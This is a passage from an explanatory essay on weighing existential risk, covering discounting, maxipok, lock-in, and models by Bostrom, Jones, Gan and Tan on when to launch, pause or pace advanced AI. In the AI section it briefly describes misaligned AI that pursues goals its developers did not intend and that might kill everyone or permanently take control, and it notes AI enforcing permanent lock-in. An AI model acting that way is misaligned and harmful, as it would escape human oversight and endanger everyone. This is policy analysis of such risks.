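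The paradox probably explains little of the world's present neglect of these dangers. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount the future by about 33% a year on average, and macroeconomic models use about 5%. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk per century would add only about 0.2 percentage points to either rate.

### People who may never exist

The premise that more good lives are better is also open to dispute. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then terrible for everyone it kills, but it is no loss to people who are never born. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion people. He thought a person-affecting utilitarian should see this as a very important problem, on roughly the same scale as poverty and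 disease, but not as one that overrides all others. The balance changes if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy much better technology, because they would then have a reason to want it sooner. (The next section covers his 2026 analysis of AI from the standpoint of existing people.)

This view fits the common judgement that a couple does nothing wrong by having no children, even if the children would have been happy. Its main difficulty is Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few centuries they change who exists. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it leaks in 300 years. The victims would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, but most people still think it was wrong.

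The example gives a good reason to care how future people fare, but it doesn't show that there should be more of them. Many people seem to accept that further claim to some extent. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good.

### Is survival all that matters?

Some critics of Bostrom's rule share his concern for the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine that advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

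If the future would be worth 100 without the world government, its expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. As with the factory in the first section, there are two effects. The world government adds 1 by raising the chance of survival and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would count only the first effect and choose the world government. The rule would give full weight to a tyranny bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, but none to a smaller permanent loss.

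A commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, replies that a rule of thumb will sometimes be wrong, and that critics should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. That is fair, and Bostrom presented maxipok only as a rule of thumb. But in this case it is easy to do better by asking how much worse the future would have to get to cancel out the benefit, and the answer is 1%.

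Maxipok would be reliable if nearly every future were either almost worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all get close to the best possible future over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a permanent dictator might never care what is good, and groups with different values might divide up the available resources. They want people to pay attention to any decision that could fix values or institutions permanently, such as how to share out space or what rights to give digital minds. They think such a "lock-in" is at least as likely this century as extinction, partly because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If lock-in is much less likely than they think, the effects of most changes other than extinction will fade, and survival will matter more.

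Another way to defend the rule is to drop the premise that value adds up without limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people live happily, in freedom and at peace. Hardly anyone would give up that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has an upper limit, and a few thousand years of such a world come close to it, the next billion years add little. A limit would also keep the case for preventing extinction from justifying unlimited costs.

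But an upper limit has odd consequences. Saving humanity would matter less if happy aliens already lived in a distant galaxy. It is also hard to believe there is a limit to how bad suffering can be. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could outweigh everything good about survival, and extinction would look like the better outcome.

### What can a government ask of people now alive?

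Someone can accept all three premises and still deny that a government should act on them at any cost. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what passes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus whatever citizens would willingly pay to benefit the distant future. The US government already counts some of what people would pay to help others. When the Department of Justice wrote rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the cost would be justified if each person who doesn't use a wheelchair were willing to pay a few pennies.

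They expect this policy to lower existential risk almost as much as a strictly longtermist one, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and measures added after them reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered germ, and that safer research and a detection network would each halve it. Either measure alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second lowers it by only another 0.25.

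A government that wanted to save present lives would still have somewhat different priorities from a longtermist one. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. The first government would therefore spend relatively more on preventing nuclear war, and the longtermist one relatively more on AI and pandemics.

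Diminishing returns don't fully resolve the overshooting objection. If a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is worth a year of everyone's life, the last small reductions are worth making too. Shulman and Thornley's better reply is that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want, and a practical reason to commit to this publicly. Voters who suspect that longtermists would impose heavy burdens once in power will keep them out of office, and both present and future people will lose measures that would have helped them.

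The duty to give also has limits. Under many moral views, people may keep a reasonable share of their time and money for their own lives even when giving it away would do more good. Critics of utilitarianism first made this point about giving to the poor, and it applies at least as strongly to sacrifices for people who may never exist. Contractualists, who compare the complaints of individuals, would add that someone who never exists has no complaint to weigh against the serious complaint of a patient who loses her medical care.

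A government should still ask for moderate sacrifices, and it can choose who makes them. If it taxed the rich, that patient would keep her care. If it borrowed, part of the cost would pass to later taxpayers, who would inherit more debt and less capital but would also gain the most if the measure works.

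## How do these methods apply to slowing down advanced AI?

Delaying an AI system is also a safety measure. It gives researchers time to make the system less dangerous, but people get the system's benefits later or miss them. If the system could do medical research much better than people can, some people could die because of the delay, as they can when a medicine is delayed.

The debate is mostly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might come just before it. People who favour delay fear that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developers did not intend, and that it might kill everyone or permanently take control.

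### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024, first circulated as Jones 2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Suppose each year of using AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of losing every future year is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should never switch it on.

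As in Aschenbrenner's model, getting richer makes life more valuable relative to extra consumption. At the 1% risk, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer after running a 33% risk of extinction. If utility is a constant minus the reciprocal of consumption, as it was for the household in the first section, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

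The second function has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, where being dead counts as 0, a year of life at today's income is worth 6 and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's income should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death for infinite wealth. After discounting, ordinary growth of 2% a year would make up half the difference, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to about 7%.

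The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting if people must either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and all the risk comes at the start. In the columns with lower mortality, AI also cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%.

| Utility depends on | 10% growth | 10% growth, lower mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lower mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the logarithm of consumption | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
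| −1 divided by consumption | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| −1 divided by consumption squared | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Lower mortality matters so much in this model because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Halving mortality raises the discounted value of the future by a third, so people should accept a 25% risk for that alone. But Jones simply assumes the halving. If success had only an even chance of lowering mortality, the 29% in the middle row would fall to about 19%.

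Giving more weight to the future, by using a lower discount rate, can raise or lower the limit. The 7.1% falls to 3.1% because there is more to lose. But the 30% rises to 91%, because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time and the model counts their total welfare. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better has little reason to accept the 91% figure.

These calculations leave out what researchers could learn during a delay. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. If AI would bring 30% growth, the pause made people worse off in most of the cases Houlden tried, because it delayed that growth. In the most favourable case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%.

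### What if AI could stop ageing?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, for whom longer life would be the main benefit. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, as critics often describe it, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

The average person has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that rate for life would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence made this possible for everyone, and *P* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

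(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people give less weight to years in the distant future.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Limit with no discounting | Limit at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
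| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 99% | 72% |

### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, when the system is safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one. Bostrom's timing model implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

During a year's wait, a share *m*₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. The small last term accounts for the extra year that people who wait get to live before they take the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If *P* is 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 2 percentage points a year.

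If safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the formula also gives the best time to launch.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
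| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and soon becomes unnecessary when progress is very fast. The waits get longer if the benefit of success is smaller. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the 8-month wait in the second row would become 11 years.

The 2.5% also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has 40 years left because most people are unlikely to die soon and become much more likely to die in old age. With the real death rate, waiting another year when the risk is 20% is worthwhile if the risk falls by about half a percentage point, not 2.

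Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on a person's age. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year benefits from waiting only if the AI risk falls from 20% to about 12%. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

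Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In 2021 Damon Binder derived a similar condition in which the cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Ord's estimates leave a risk of roughly 7% a century from causes other than AI, or 0.08% a year. If a successful launch would end those dangers, and AI's own risk is 20%, humanity should wait as long as that risk falls by more than about 0.06 percentage points a year. That is about a thirtieth of the fall that Bostrom's figures require. (In "Astronomical Waste" he had accepted far longer delays for the sake of future people.)

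### The case for a short pause at the end

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Researchers could then test the real system, watch it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. They would make the easiest improvements first, so progress would slow again within a year or two.

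Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and researchers can halve it in the first year. That drop of 10 percentage points is far more than the 2 needed to justify waiting. If they could cut the risk only from 10% to 9% in the second year, waiting another year would not be worthwhile on Bostrom's figures. For many combinations of assumptions, he finds that the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should even hurry to build the system so that they can start the most productive safety work sooner.

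He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. As with quasi-option value, a pause is worth more when decision-makers will act on what they learn.

A pause could also last too long. By Bostrom's figures, a two-year pause that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% raises expected remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,200. But if the pause has more than about a 7% chance of becoming permanent, which would leave everyone with 40 years to live, launching at once is better. Bostrom thinks a pause could become permanent if the people in charge always have reasons of their own to wait a little longer.

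### Objections to the surgery comparison

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of dying as a wait of less than 10 years does now. He treats this as a variation on the main model, but it matters a great deal, because if medicine gave people the same long life without superintelligence, the risk of a launch would be justified only if superintelligence made life better in other ways.

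Another objection is that the same arithmetic would justify killing people. A treatment that killed 97 in every 100 people at random and gave the other three 1,400 more years of life would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42, so a government that cared only about the average should give it to everyone. A defender could answer, as Frick does about his risky vaccine, that everyone gets the same prospect and that it is an improvement. But Frick's argument relies on a choice that people would make for themselves, and hardly anyone would choose this treatment.

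Bostrom recognises that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this by making later years only mildly less valuable. With his degree of risk aversion, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, which lowers the 97% limit only to 93%. Lowering it to 50% would require a power of about 0.2.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Olle Häggström objects that the analysis sets future people aside. Bostrom acknowledges this, leaves that perspective for later work and denies that his paper supports any particular policy. But existing people may care about humanity's future for its own sake, so a count of their remaining years does not capture everything they want. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels out old people's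 concern for their grandchildren, but this argument does not cover the wish for humanity to continue.

Häggström also asks who would consent to the risk. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he does not require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient can refuse an operation, while an AI developer would be putting eight billion people at risk, including many who would rather live out their 40 years.

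### Danger from time and danger from progress

In Bostrom's model, the danger from AI comes all at once, at launch. It could also build up gradually, in two ways. A system already in use might cause a catastrophe in any month, so the danger grows with time. Training each stronger system adds danger too, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the first danger to that of each day spent high on a mountain, and the second to that of each stretch climbed.

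Suppose AI goes through ten advances. Each advance carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each month between advances carries a 0.3% chance. If each stage takes two months, the total risk is about 15%. If developers go at half the speed, they make the same ten advances but face the monthly risk for twice as long, so the total rises to 20%. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. If safety research during the slower development halved both the risk per advance and the risk per month, the total would fall to about 10%.

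Gan finds the same effect in a more detailed model. Rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety research would delay the most advanced systems by a year. If the safety research were useless, the rules would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The timing of a pause also matters because today's systems may be fairly safe to run while researchers learn from them, whereas a very powerful one might be dangerous every month it runs. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause therefore protects people more than a late one, contrary to Bostrom's advice. A late pause does better if researchers learn much more from advanced systems and much of what they learned from earlier ones no longer applies. Under both assumptions, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning of an 18-month period of rapid progress to the ninth month.

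### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments may want to promise both that AI will never be too dangerous and that safety rules won't let a rival country overtake them. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. In his scenario, three American companies go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The government limits the companies' combined risk to about 4.9% a month and allows a delay of at most a year.

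Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits. To comply, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving would take 2.9 months if they devoted all the companies' computing power to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. They have 30 months, including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, they can't finish in time, and the government can't keep both promises.

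One plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed:

1. For the first year, the companies use all their computing power for safety research.
2. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so they can then develop AI along the original path with an eighth of it instead of half.
3. They use the rest for more safety research until the final system is ready.

At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get 13% less value from AI over five years, but they get none for the first two and a half years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a different plan would also leave an 8% risk but reduce the value to customers by only about 4% over five years.

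These figures follow from untested assumptions. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is many times the median answers in the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same group's judgement that strict regulation would lower the risk to about 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a one-year pause. The model can therefore show what follows if safety research works well, but it doesn't provide evidence that such research works well.

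If the assumptions are right, a year's delay is easily worthwhile even for people alive today. By Bostrom's generous estimate, 2.5% of them would die during the year, while the chance of a good outcome for the rest would rise from 25% to 92%. The limit on monthly danger would not guarantee this improvement by itself, because a danger of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. A government that wants a low total risk should therefore limit the total as well.

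Safety research doesn't have to delay AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), companies take the extra computing power for safety research from their customers and keep developing AI at full speed. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. A delay should then be judged by how much further it would lower the risk.

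### Why developers accept more risk than society should

Even if everyone agreed about the danger, competing developers might not wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers who each want to deploy AGI first. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing nothing, deploying reduces a developer's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each developer's payoff by 400, whoever caused it.

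A developer who expects its rival to deploy if it holds back faces the same chance of catastrophe either way. The 400 loss therefore cancels out of the decision, and going first is worthwhile if (1 − *P*) × 100 > 10, which is true for any risk below 90%. With no rival, the developer would also count the 400 and accept a risk of at most 18%. A planner who counted both developers' losses would accept at most 10%.

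| Who decides | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| A developer sure that the rival will deploy otherwise | 90% |
| A developer who sees an even chance that the rival will hold back | 30% |
| A developer with no rival | 18% |
| A planner for both developers | 10% |

Tan calls the range where developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The prospect of a worse catastrophe does not discourage a developer who is sure the rival will go ahead, but it lowers the risk that society should accept. The table's second row, which is not part of Tan's model, shows how much the developer's decision depends on that certainty. A credible sign that a rival would wait could discourage deployment more than another warning about the danger. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that developers can cooperate before a race begins if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage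 of going first.

A developer who thinks the rival is careless has another reason to hurry. If its own system has a 20% risk and the rival's has 30%, going first reduces the expected loss by 40. Both developers may believe this about each other, but they can't both be right.

Tan's planner also considers only the two developers. Billions of other people would suffer in a catastrophe, and many would benefit from success, so the 10% is not an estimate of what society should accept. The gap between private and social limits would remain unless the public gained far more from AI than the developers did.

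Tan proposes making the winner share the prize. If the loser received half, neither developer would gain by going first. Governments could also require a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Closing the gap completely would take a deposit of twice what the catastrophe would cost one developer. No company could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches.

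### Proposals to ban or pace AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say countries should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom thinks they want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

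If they are right about the danger, Bostrom's calculations support them. At a 99% risk of disaster, launching now gives people an expected 14 years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. If safety research removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under his formula would be about 30 years. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a disaster is and how fast research can reduce that risk. For someone who also counts future generations, a long but temporary ban can be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

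A ban could also backfire. Bostrom worries that development would move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security would put it under military control. If computer chips kept improving during the ban, AI might advance dangerously fast once the ban ended. Strict worldwide enforcement would prevent some of this but could lead towards the permanent tyranny discussed earlier. Nobody has measured how likely these outcomes are, and they depend heavily on how the ban is designed. For example, an agreement that also stopped military projects would avoid the risk of military control.

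Proposals to "pace" AI, by slowing it without stopping it for good, were prominent in the second half of 2026. In August the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for American regulation, which Gan summarises:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced systems, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
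- a rule that companies may use only older models, for instance nine months behind the newest, for AI research;
- a limit on the existential risk from each company, such as 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing. He thought slower progress could give safety research and testing an extra year or two. Gan's November paper still treats all of these as proposals, and enforcing them would be difficult. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power, but they have more trouble telling safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Assessors would also have to estimate a 1% monthly risk of something that has never happened.

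How long a pause can last depends on how far behind the rivals are. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause only until it has used up its lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, and it is not clear who has it. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer pause would need an agreement between the two countries. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.
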